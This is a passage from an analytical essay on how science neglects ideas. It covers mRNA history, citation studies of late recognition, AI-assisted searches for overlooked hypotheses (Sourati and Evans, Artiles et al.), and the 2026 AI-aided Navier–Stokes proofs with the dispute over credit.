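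Karikó met the immunologist Drew Weissman in 1997, and together they found a way to avoid the inflammation. *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* traces their solution to a clue from transfer RNA, another kind of RNA. They realised that this RNA might behave differently because cells modify it chemically, not because of its size. In 2005 they showed that synthetic RNA with modified building blocks avoided setting off immune sensors in mammalian cells.

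Three journals had turned the paper down, and one called it "an incremental advancement". Accounts of the rejections differ. Bansal (2023) names *Nature* and *Science* and quotes reviewers who found the work "not novel", whereas Times Higher Education reports that *Nature* rejected it without sending it to reviewers. The evidence that some editors undervalued the result is therefore stronger than the evidence that RNA experts did.

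Citations don't suggest complete neglect either. Academia Europaea's *Karikó Katalin* lists 245 citations for a 2012 study of modified mRNA in mice and 377 for a 2017 paper in which a single low dose of modified mRNA protected against Zika virus. The totals are undated, so many may have come after the pandemic began. But *Nature* published the Zika paper nearly four years before the first Covid vaccines, so opinion had started to change before the pandemic.

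A forecaster trained on the literature of 1995 would have found fading interest in mRNA therapy and correctly predicted little work on it. It would probably have made the same forecast after the 2005 paper, and Bansal puts wide acceptance more than a decade later. A better judgement was hard to make in 1995, when nobody knew how to stop the inflammation, but much easier in 2005, because the new paper offered a remedy for this main objection. A cautious funder could still have expected failure, since packaging remained difficult and results in cultured cells might not carry over to patients. But the chance of success had risen sharply while the number of papers had hardly changed, so calling the 2005 result incremental looks like a worse mistake than refusing the grants ten years earlier.

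A record of why researchers had left would have helped in both cases. Someone who knew that researchers had given up on mRNA largely because it caused inflammation would have known which result to watch for. A forecaster that learns only from the number of papers treats a topic with one known obstacle the same as a topic with no promise.

### The ideas that stayed neglected

People tell these two stories because they ended well. A scientist who spends 20 years on an idea that never works doesn't win a Nobel Prize and rarely gets news coverage. Anyone who studies only the successes will conclude that neglected ideas are usually good and stubborn researchers are usually right. Judging a whole group by the members that succeeded is called *survivorship bias*.

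Suppose a field neglects 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are valuable. Somebody keeps working on half of the valuable ones and a fifth of the others, since good ideas give encouraging results more often. Then 5 valuable ideas and 198 worthless ones have a determined supporter. An idea with a determined supporter has about a 2.5% chance of being valuable, compared with 1% for neglected ideas overall. The histories are about the 5 supporters who were right, but more than 97% of the determined supporters were wrong.

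Citation records give a rough idea of how much research stays neglected. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) used a database of 35.2 million papers from 1900 to 2011, about 36% of which had no citations by the end of that period. Some were too recent to have any, and a paper can be useful without being cited, but most of the older ones will probably never attract attention. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015) cites an earlier finding that, among papers with almost no citations, the chance of late recognition falls steeply the longer they are neglected.

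### How often recognition comes late

A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Earlier studies picked these papers out with arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum number of quiet years. Ke and colleagues instead gave each of the 22.4 million papers with at least one citation a score,

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication. ℓₜ is the number the paper would have had in that year if its citations had moved in a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. The sum runs over the years up to the peak. A paper that gains two more citations each year than the year before scores zero. One that has no citations for ten years and then gets 20 in the next scores 90.

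A score of 90 would put a paper in the top 1%, which starts at about 33, but not in the top thousand, which all score at least 318. Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores that would separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) still calls it more or less rare. Both descriptions can be right, since 1% of these papers is a small share but more than 200,000 papers.

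A paper's early citations do little to predict a late burst. When Ke and colleagues randomly reassigned citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total, the highest score was 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722. A model in which papers gain citations in proportion to the number they already have also failed to produce such late bursts. A forecaster that projects early citations forward would miss these papers.

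About 80% of the top thousand papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. One of them, from 1958, describes a method for making graphite oxide. It became popular around 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted ways to produce it. The method had few uses in 1965, so it would be harsh to blame the chemists of that time for ignoring it.

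Late citations can also give a false impression of neglect. The paper that introduced Fisher's exact test is among the high scorers in statistics, but scientists used the test for decades without always citing the paper. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, also scores high. Its citations took off around 2002, long after the technique had become standard. Because citations can lag behind use in this way, the data probably overstate how often good ideas go unused.

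### What a short citation window misses

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured papers' novelty first and then followed them forwards, which protects against survivorship bias better than starting from successes. They searched 661,643 articles published in 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from more distant subjects. About 89% of the articles had no new pairs, and the top 1% in each field were classed as highly novel. The table compares the highly novel articles with similar papers that had no new pairs, using citations over 15 years.

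| Outcome | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the most cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Among the most cited 10%, as against the middle 80% | 18% higher |
| Among the least cited 10%, as against the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Among the most cited 1%, counting only citations from the paper's own field | No clear difference |
| Among the most cited 1%, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher |

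Novel papers are therefore riskier as well as more promising. The 57% is a relative increase, and the absolute difference is small. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. Even this may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years, which excluded some of the failures.

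The advantage takes time to appear. When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the top 1%. They became clearly more likely only from the fourth year, and for moderately novel papers this took nine years. Anyone who ranks papers by citations after two years will therefore tend to rank novel work too low, and a model trained on early counts, such as Scientific Judge, may do the same. Funding decisions come even earlier, and Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

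### Neglect across the whole genome

Histories and citation studies both start from published work. With human genes, researchers can also count what nobody has studied, because biologists have a list of the genes. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of human genes had never been the subject of a full publication, while 5% accounted for half of the literature. They estimate that, at the rate of recent decades, it would take at least another 50 years to study every gene sufficiently.

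Attention to genes is easy to forecast because it changes little. The number of papers on each gene in the current decade correlated at 0.84 with the number in earlier periods. Even within families of closely related genes, the first entry usually has more papers than the second. Stoeger and colleagues found only six genes with a strong recent rise in attention, and each rise followed recognition of the gene's medical importance. A forecast of no change would have been accurate for nearly every gene but wrong about these six, the ones a laboratory would most have wanted to know about.

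Practical difficulty explains some of the neglect, and the genes without a full publication turn up less often in large-scale experiments. But Stoeger and colleagues describe a group of genes that have changed little over evolution, tolerate mutations badly and are accessible to experiments. The group includes MTOR, one of the most studied genes in cell biology, as well as IPO9 and ANKRD52, about which biologists know very little. Evidence for a better judgement was therefore already available, although it doesn't prove that IPO9 matters as much as MTOR. A search program could look for similar cases, as Sourati and Evans's system does in other fields.

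Researchers mostly kept studying familiar genes even when COVID-19 gave them an urgent reason to study new ones. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* finds that researchers ignored genes identified by genome-wide studies of the disease unless those genes had been studied more than most before the pandemic. The analysis came early in the pandemic and could not determine how important each gene was, so some of the omissions may have been harmless.

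### Whether breakthroughs narrow a field

The success of neural networks made them the consensus that other ideas have to compete with. Lu and colleagues used 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 to test whether this success has narrowed the field. They picked the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and measured how unequally papers were spread over the words, on a scale where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean that a few words dominate. The figure stayed close to 0.26 until 2017, even after AlexNet. That year, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and over the next eight years the figure rose to 0.33. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Of the 918,862 times researchers moved from one branch of computer science to another, 54% were moves into AI.

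Lu and colleagues also report that reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. This result is weaker, because the reviews from before 2021 all come from one conference, ICLR, and most of the other 44 venues appear only from 2023. They put each venue's scores on a common scale, but that can't fully correct for the change in who was reviewing.

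In their last measurement, Lu and colleagues treat each noun as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next, and as dead after three years without that status. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and declined after each jump. Towards the end of each cycle, the number of living nouns fell below the growth curve they had fitted, and the shortfall was larger after the Transformer than after AlexNet.

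Lu and colleagues infer from this that a bigger breakthrough captures more of a field's attention and so uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would have come from. That is possible, but the measurements don't establish it. The comparison between bigger and smaller breakthroughs rests on two completed cycles at most, and Lu and colleagues say that too few years have passed since 2022 for a firm conclusion. Some of the latest decline may also reflect missing data, because a noun needs ten papers in the following year to count and the data end in December 2025. Nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas, since "attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in abstracts long before 2017, though they did get the same pattern with phrases.

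Lu and colleagues' comparison with structural biology partly counts against the inference. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, introduced fairly few new terms, but it restored some of the field's variety by reviving old ideas that had nearly died out. Researchers could finally work on proteins whose structures they had been unable to determine. A shortage of ideas should also eventually make breakthroughs rarer, but by Lu and colleagues' own count, computer science had three major ones in 14 years.

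The history of neural networks partly supports their worry, since the 2012 breakthrough came from a programme that most of the field had abandoned. But a few groups kept it going. Narrowing does the most damage if it drives out groups like these, and losing them would barely change an average over millions of abstracts.

Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, now in force at several conferences, that authors who submit more papers must review more. Five prolific scientists out of 100 came to dominate the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their interests. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The model measured low quality by how far an author departed from familiar ground, and the simulated reviewers penalised distance from their own interests 7.5 times as heavily as low quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation only as proof that this effect could occur.

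AI agents that choose their own topics could narrow research further. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent designs and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed much closer to their starting papers than later human work did. Similar agents working from the machine learning literature of 2000 would probably have suggested improvements to the methods popular then.

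## Sourati and Evans: finding research that people would miss

A forecast of what researchers will do also indicates what they will probably leave undone. A system can therefore penalise popular topics and search for promising work that few people are likely to take up. If AI is narrowing research, such a search could help widen it again. The University of Chicago reports that the sociologist James Evans and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists' use of AI had shrunk the range of topics studied by 4.63%.

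Researchers were searching for overlooked connections before modern AI. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, but hardly anyone read both groups of papers. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and later experiments supported the idea. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, automate this kind of search, but they start with the opposite task of predicting what people will find.

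### Estimating what is within reach

Sourati and Evans count a discovery as the first report linking a known material to a property, such as a compound that turns heat into electricity or an existing drug that treats a disease. They build a network from the papers of the previous five years, in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties in its title and abstract. A program then takes random walks through the network:

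1. It starts at a property, such as the ability to store a reversible electric charge pattern (ferroelectricity).
2. It picks a random paper that mentions the property.
3. It picks an author or a material from that paper.
4. It picks another paper with the same author or material, and continues in this way for up to 20 steps.

A step from one author to another represents a conversation between collaborators, and a step from one material to another represents reading. If many walks from a property pass near a material, many researchers could connect the two. Authors make up more than 99.95% of the medical network, so the program gives authors and materials an equal chance at each step to keep the walks from consisting almost entirely of authors.

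After 250,000 walks, Sourati and Evans remove the authors from the resulting sequences and give what remains to Word2Vec, a program that assigns similar lists of numbers to words that occur near each other. Their predictions are the 50 materials whose lists are closest to the property's. For comparison, they also run Word2Vec on the text of the abstracts alone.

| Field | Candidates | Forecast from | Share of predictions that came true |
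|---|---|---|---|
| Three energy-related properties | About 100,000 compounds | 2001 | On average, about twice that of the text model |
| 100 diseases | About 4,000 approved drugs | 2001 | 43% higher than for the text model |
| COVID-19 | About 4,000 approved drugs | Start of 2020 | 36–38% after a year, against 10% for the text model |

Sourati and Evans describe their model's COVID-19 result as 350–400% higher than the text model's, but their 38% is 3.8 times the text model's 10%, an increase of 280%. The text model was also easy to beat. About 7% of all the drugs in the pool entered a COVID-19 trial by August 2021, so the text model was not much better than picking drugs at random.

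Information about researchers explains only part of the network's advantage over the text model. When Sourati and Evans ran a different model on the network, including authors raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials, from 50% to 58% for ferroelectric ones and from 58% to 74% for solar materials. They suspect that the network also does better because it leaves out vague words in abstracts.

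A COVID-19 prediction counted as correct if somebody registered a trial of the drug, whatever the trial found. The treatments that Sourati and Evans's model correctly predicted and the text model missed include oxygen, zinc, vitamin D and silver. They also include progesterone, which researchers tried because fewer women than men were dying and the hormone may calm the immune system. The model had learned what doctors would think of trying, so it was good at forecasting which treatments would be popular.

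The network can also predict who will make a discovery. Of the 50 researchers it ranked most likely to report a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, 40% did so within a year. Sourati and Evans acknowledge that someone could use this as a "scoop-machine" to get ahead of researchers already pursuing the same discovery. They expect the unfairness to fade once everybody has such tools. It probably would, but a scoop would still do little more than make the discovery happen sooner.

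### Turning the forecast into a penalty

To find what people would miss, Sourati and Evans use the same network but a simpler measure, the number of steps on the shortest path from the property to the material through shared authors. A long path means that few people are likely to connect the two. Since most remote pairs are also nonsense, they add a second score for scientific plausibility, which is how close the material and the property are in the text model. They put both scores on a common scale with an average of zero and combine them as

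s = βa + (1 − |β|)p,

where a is the material's remoteness from researchers and p is its plausibility. The setting β runs from −1 to 1. Negative values favour materials that researchers are likely to reach, zero ignores the researchers, and positive values favour materials they are likely to miss.

Suppose there are three candidate thermoelectric materials. A is plausible and familiar to the field, B is nearly as plausible but remote from it, and C is implausible and very remote.

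| Material | Remoteness a | Plausibility p | Score at β = −0.3 | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 1.5 | **1.35** | **1.50** | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.20 | **1.14** | 1.04 |
| C | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.30 | −1.00 | −0.10 | **1.40** |

A moderate penalty on popularity moves the choice from A to B, which is the purpose of the method. A heavy penalty moves it to C, because the rule adds the two scores and enough remoteness can make up for any lack of promise.

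If a result is equally useful whoever finds it, the counterfactual value of looking for it is roughly the chance that it is there multiplied by the chance that nobody else would find it. Suppose those chances are 60% and 10% for A, 50% and 60% for B, and 5% and 95% for C. The products are 6%, 30% and just under 5%, so C comes last despite its remoteness. Sourati and Evans use a similar product to choose β. They estimate the probability that a suggestion is both promising and missed by scientists, and find that it is most consistently high for β between 0.2 and 0.3.

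### What "outperform published discoveries" means

As Sourati and Evans raised β, fewer of the suggestions came true, and for most properties the ones that did took longer. For COVID-19, no suggestions made with β above 0.4 came true during the period they studied. The penalty therefore steers the system away from what people find. But a time-split test can't show whether the suggestions that didn't come true were any good, because a system that avoids what people find will match few later papers either way.

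Sourati and Evans therefore turned to theoretical calculations, which don't depend on whether anyone has studied the material. For thermoelectricity, they used quantum-mechanical estimates of the power factor, a major part of how well a material turns heat into electricity. For ferroelectricity, they used calculated electric polarisation, and for diseases, the distance between the drug and the disease in a network of interacting proteins. Such scores were available for 178 of the 404 properties.

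Sourati and Evans write that their unusual hypotheses "outperform published discoveries", meaning that the suggestions had a higher average calculated score than the materials that scientists later reported. They had not tested the suggested links in experiments. Evans told Axios (*AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas*, 2023) that the findings matter only if they deliver results, and that he was building experiments with several laboratories.

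The comparison with published discoveries also doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding people, since a list chosen for plausibility alone might beat those discoveries too. Comparing suggestions made with and without the penalty is more informative. The next table does this for three diseases, using Sourati and Evans's detailed published results. "Found" is the percentage of suggestions that matched later discoveries, and "score" is the average protein score.

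| Disease | Found at β = 0 | Found at β = 0.4 | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alopecia (hair loss) | 37% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease) | 52% | 28% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Hypertension | 3% | 9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Sourati and Evans highlight alopecia among their examples, and they infer from such cases that scientists have overworked familiar topics. Leishmaniasis is more typical. For about three-quarters of the first 128 diseases in their alphabetical list, the score was lower at β = 0.2 than at β = 0, though usually not by much. For hypertension, the penalty even raised the share that people went on to find. So on this measure, avoiding the crowd usually leads to slightly less promising research. That may well be worthwhile for work that nobody else would do, but the result is weaker than the headline claim.

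The calculations are only proxies. A drug that acts on the proteins involved in a disease could make the disease worse, and a compound with an excellent power factor may be impossible to manufacture. Sourati and Evans call the scores conservative because they rest on theories that scientists already accept. That is fair for ideas that current theory undervalues, but relying on accepted theory can also make an idea look better than it is.

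### Why the second score matters most

This method uses the forecast of human attention only to set candidates aside. The reason to study the rest has to come from the plausibility score because, as Khosrowi objects, a discovery is not good merely because it is unlikely. The neglected gene C1orf106 was a promising choice because of its strong genetic link to ulcerative colitis, but thousands of other neglected genes have no such evidence.

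The share of suggestions that work depends heavily on the quality of the second score. Suppose 1,000 combinations lie outside researchers' reach and 10 of them would work. A weak test that passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones leaves 8 good and 198 bad, so about one suggestion in 26 works. A strong test that passes 80% of the good ones and only 1% of the bad ones leaves 8 good and about 10 bad, so almost half work. Both searches are equally good at avoiding what researchers would try anyway, but a laboratory would have the resources to follow up only the second set of suggestions.

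Materials science allows an unusually strong test because physicists can calculate some properties of a compound before anyone makes it. Researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a new teaching method will work or whether a sociological theory will explain anything. Even in materials science, Sourati and Evans chose their suggestions by text similarity and used the calculations only to check them afterwards. A laboratory that trusted the calculations could use them to rank the candidates, then use the forecast to drop those that rivals are about to test.

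### Unlikely ideas about language models

Research on language models has no such calculations, so it is a harder test of the approach. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) searched for ideas that are coherent but unlikely to occur to anyone in the field. They had a language model break 16,068 conference papers into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". A typical paper contains three or four atoms, and they treated a new combination of three as a new idea.

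Artiles and colleagues trained two small models on these atoms. The coherence model learns which atoms appear together in papers and gives high scores to combinations that look like a real paper. The availability model is given some of the atoms an author has used and learns to recognise the author's other atoms. It can then estimate how close a new combination is to each of 39,791 authors. Artiles and colleagues take the median over the closest authors, so that one researcher who publishes on everything can't make an idea count as available to the whole community. They could not reuse Sourati and Evans's distances because machine learning researchers publish so broadly that nearly every pair of atoms is within two steps.

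The final ranking again adds two standardised scores,

F = (1 − β)C + βU,

where C is coherence and U is unavailability. Artiles and colleagues scored all 3.4 million combinations at β = 0.7, kept the best 300, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write each one up as a proposal.

To test the scores, they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and compared the top 10,000 combinations with the 2,424 that appeared in papers from 2025. Of these, 1,411 were new, meaning no earlier paper in the collection contained all three atoms.

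| Setting | All 2025 combinations found | New combinations found |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |
| β = 0 (coherence only) | 762 | 29 |
| β = 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| β = 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Coherence alone did very well, but almost entirely by finding combinations that researchers had used before. A moderate penalty on availability raised the number of new combinations from 29 to 40. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the difference is small and Artiles and colleagues tried eleven settings. By β = 0.6, the list was only slightly better than chance, and Artiles and colleagues generated their proposals at 0.7. A system that avoids ideas researchers are likely to pursue should have a low match rate, so a low rate doesn't count against the proposals, but it does mean they need other evidence.

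The availability score is rough. Artiles and colleagues tested whether it could match researchers who were not in the training data to the papers they later published in 2025. Its AUC was about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was higher, about 0.66, for combinations of atoms that a researcher had used separately but never together. Plenty of people may therefore have thought of an idea that the model scores as unavailable.

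Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated the quality of one proposal from each method. The system's proposals and those from combinations chosen by Claude both averaged 4.03, ahead of random combinations (3.75) and those chosen by Gemini (3.68). Ten ratings per method are too few for these gaps to mean much. The good score for random combinations suggests that Claude, which wrote up the proposals for every method, can make almost any three ideas sound reasonable.

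Artiles and colleagues also had AI agents carry out ten ideas from each method by running small experiments and writing a report. A language model compared the anonymized reports and placed the system's at the 63rd percentile on average, Claude's at the 57th, Gemini's at the 50th and the random ones at the 30th. When human experts judged ten pairs of reports, the model agreed with the majority on eight. This is better evidence than ratings of proposals because the agents tried the ideas. It supports the claim that the system's ideas are about as good as Claude's and clearly better than random ones.

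The system's clearest advantage is variety. By a measure that discounts overlapping ideas, its 300 proposals counted as 225 distinct ones. Claude's counted as 57 when it chose each combination separately, but 198 when it could see its whole list, so a good prompt closes most of the gap. As the agents worked on Claude's ideas, the ideas also drifted back towards a familiar subject, interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Two of the ten began as interpretability projects and eight ended as interpretability reports, while none of the system's ten ended that way.

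### Ideas that people avoid for a reason

Researchers may have considered and rejected an idea because it is too expensive, too difficult or already known to fail. Publications rarely record such decisions, so a search for neglected combinations will return rejected ideas along with overlooked ones. Sourati and Evans partly avoid the problem in medicine by considering only approved drugs, which companies already make and doctors already know how to give. They suggest that future systems could also learn from claims that researchers know to be false.

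Artiles and colleagues concede that their system detects infeasible ideas only after the experiments have failed and used up computing time. They propose checking earlier whether the data and computing power exist and whether theory rules the idea out. That would help with obstacles that somebody has written down. Experienced researchers would catch others because they remember failed attempts that nobody recorded, so it would be sensible to show a few specialists the list of ideas before spending much on it.

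Ethical objections are more serious. Artiles and colleagues warn that their availability score can't separate ideas nobody has thought of from ideas a community avoids because they are dangerous. In a field such as virology, a search for plausible work that experts avoid could turn up the experiments they have agreed not to do. Artiles and colleagues therefore restrict the method to subjects where recombining published ideas carries little risk, and recommend screening the results.

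Even if an idea is safe and correct, there may be nobody able to use it. In the Axios article, Iyad Rahwan, who later worked on the Artiles study, warned that people may reject a machine's solution because it seems unintuitive. Scientists also have a practical reason to stay close to their colleagues. Evans explains in the University of Chicago's *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows* that they survive by having others use their ideas, which is easiest within a crowd. A finding that links two distant fields may have no natural audience in either.

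Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, add that institutions tend to support new work only if it builds on the old. They suggest that another kind of system, designed to find ideas too complex for people to think of, could avoid this requirement. But a laboratory that pursued such an idea would still need a grant, and Katalin Karikó's repeated rejections show how long that can take even when the idea is sound.

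Evans answers worries like Rahwan's by calling these ideas "cultural aliens, not cognitive aliens". People could have had these ideas if universities trained scientists in different combinations of subjects, so they should be able to understand them once somebody explains the connection. Doctors had no trouble testing fish oil for Raynaud's disorder after Swanson suggested it, which supports this view. Sourati and Evans also propose using their network to recommend collaborators who between them know both sides of a connection. This seems the most practical answer, though the more remote the hypothesis, the fewer such collaborators there will be and the harder it will be to bring them together.

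## Navier–Stokes: the value of a result that rivals also pursue

Sourati and Evans's search accounts for whether anyone else would find a result, but how soon they would find it also matters. In the autumn of 2026, two teams using AI proved closely related theorems about fluids within weeks of each other, and we can roughly estimate the value of being first from the dates.

The theorems concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids and help engineers design aircraft and meteorologists forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

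### Blowup with and without a force

In the forced version of the problem, an outside force may push on the fluid as it moves, provided the force varies smoothly. In the unforced version, the fluid starts in smooth motion and no outside force acts on it. The prize rules allow a force, and a force of zero counts as smooth, so an unforced blowup also answers the prize question, but a forced blowup leaves the unforced question open.

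OpenAI announced a forced blowup on 8 September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its energy stays finite. The terms in the equations become enormous and nearly cancel, so the remaining force is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another 17 hours of work produced a version in the proof language Lean that a computer could check.

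The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but the combined force had been rough, and keeping it smooth was the missing step. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had published proofs that kept the force smooth for three simpler systems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

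Many specialists were more interested in the unforced problem, because they wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved that a blowup with the main features of OpenAI's cannot happen if the force vanishes near the point where the speed becomes infinite. Simply removing the force from OpenAI's construction therefore would not solve the unforced problem.

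Buckmaster and Alpöge proved unforced blowup on 20 November, by a different method. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the pair computed an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version. The same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof for the unforced Euler equations, a problem that OpenAI said its agents had solved in September.

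### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working privately for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they reached their Euler result on 15 August and had verified it in Lean by 22 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.

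Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then started using their method. According to Quanta Magazine, his statement suggests that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work the pair did with OpenAI's products. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast.

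OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it offered to release its result alongside theirs. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations. In a September statement, it said it was unlikely, but possible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck's denial that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, but also reports that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic approach and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But OpenAI says the rumours partly motivated its effort, so the pair probably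 influenced when its proof appeared, even if nobody there saw their work.

### What being first is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, argues that the value of a discovery is not the value of the information itself but the value of having it earlier than we otherwise would. If a result brings a benefit of b units a year and others would reach it T years later, the team that finds it first adds

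b × T.

A result worth 10 units a year adds 5 units if a rival would have reached it six months later, while a result worth 2 units a year adds 20 if nobody else would have reached it for ten years.

This assumes a rival is certain to succeed. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that no rival ever does, and that both results stay useful for 20 years.

| | Crowded problem | Neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
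| Benefit per year | 10 | 2 |
| Time until a rival succeeds | 6 months | 10 years |
| Gain if a rival is certain to succeed | 5 | 20 |
| Gain if no rival ever succeeds | 200 | 40 |
| Expected gain with a 10% chance of no rival | 24.5 | 22 |

The crowded problem is now slightly ahead, and 20 of its 24.5 units come from the unlikely case in which every rival fails. If the chance of every rival failing is the same for both problems, the crowded one is better whenever that chance is above about 9%. A laboratory considering a popular and important problem should therefore worry more about whether all its rivals could fail than about whether the nearest one is three or six months behind.

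Having more teams makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Three independent teams, each with an even chance of success, would all fail one time in eight. If all three depend on the same assumption, the risk of that could be close to one in two. In February 2026, three mathematicians showed that almost no Euler blowup with symmetry around an axis would survive if friction were added. This lowered the chances of every team hoping to reach Navier–Stokes through such a blowup, regardless of how many there were.

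The November proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge also answers the prize question, so it gives a rough upper limit on the time OpenAI saved. If they would have finished on the same day anyway, OpenAI brought the answer forward by at most 73 days. They might have finished a proof with a forcing term much sooner. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) judged in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that extending their results to Navier–Stokes looked very feasible in the near future. But OpenAI's success may have spurred them on, and without it the November proof would then have come later.

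Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. If it was $3 million and the proof came 73 days early, having the answer would need to be worth $15 million a year to justify the cost. Practical uses are unlikely to provide that value soon, since Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that they may be years away, if they ever arrive. But OpenAI also wanted to test its new model and show the public how fast AI is improving, which the pair's proof would not have done.

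### What the delay leaves out

Tao calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. If he is right, the benefit starts when mathematicians understand a proof, which may be long after a computer has checked it. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completed a readable account of the solution that claims no original mathematics. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) then simplified two main parts of the construction. Lei and Ren deliberately worked from an existing proof, and their work may have done as much for understanding as the original did.

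Bostrom allows that a small head start can be very valuable if people use a result at once, including to build more theory. That happened to some extent here. Within the month, *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) used OpenAI's solution to show that, for a fluid starting at rest, forces that cause a blowup lie arbitrarily close to any smooth force, by certain measures of closeness. But that theorem, too, is worth only the time it saves unless nobody else would have proved it.

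A slower rival may also find a better method, and the formula leaves this out if it treats the two results as identical. The unforced proof, for example, answers a question that OpenAI's method could not. In experimental science, a second team also provides an independent check. That matters less for a theorem with a Lean proof, although people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

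### How common rivals are

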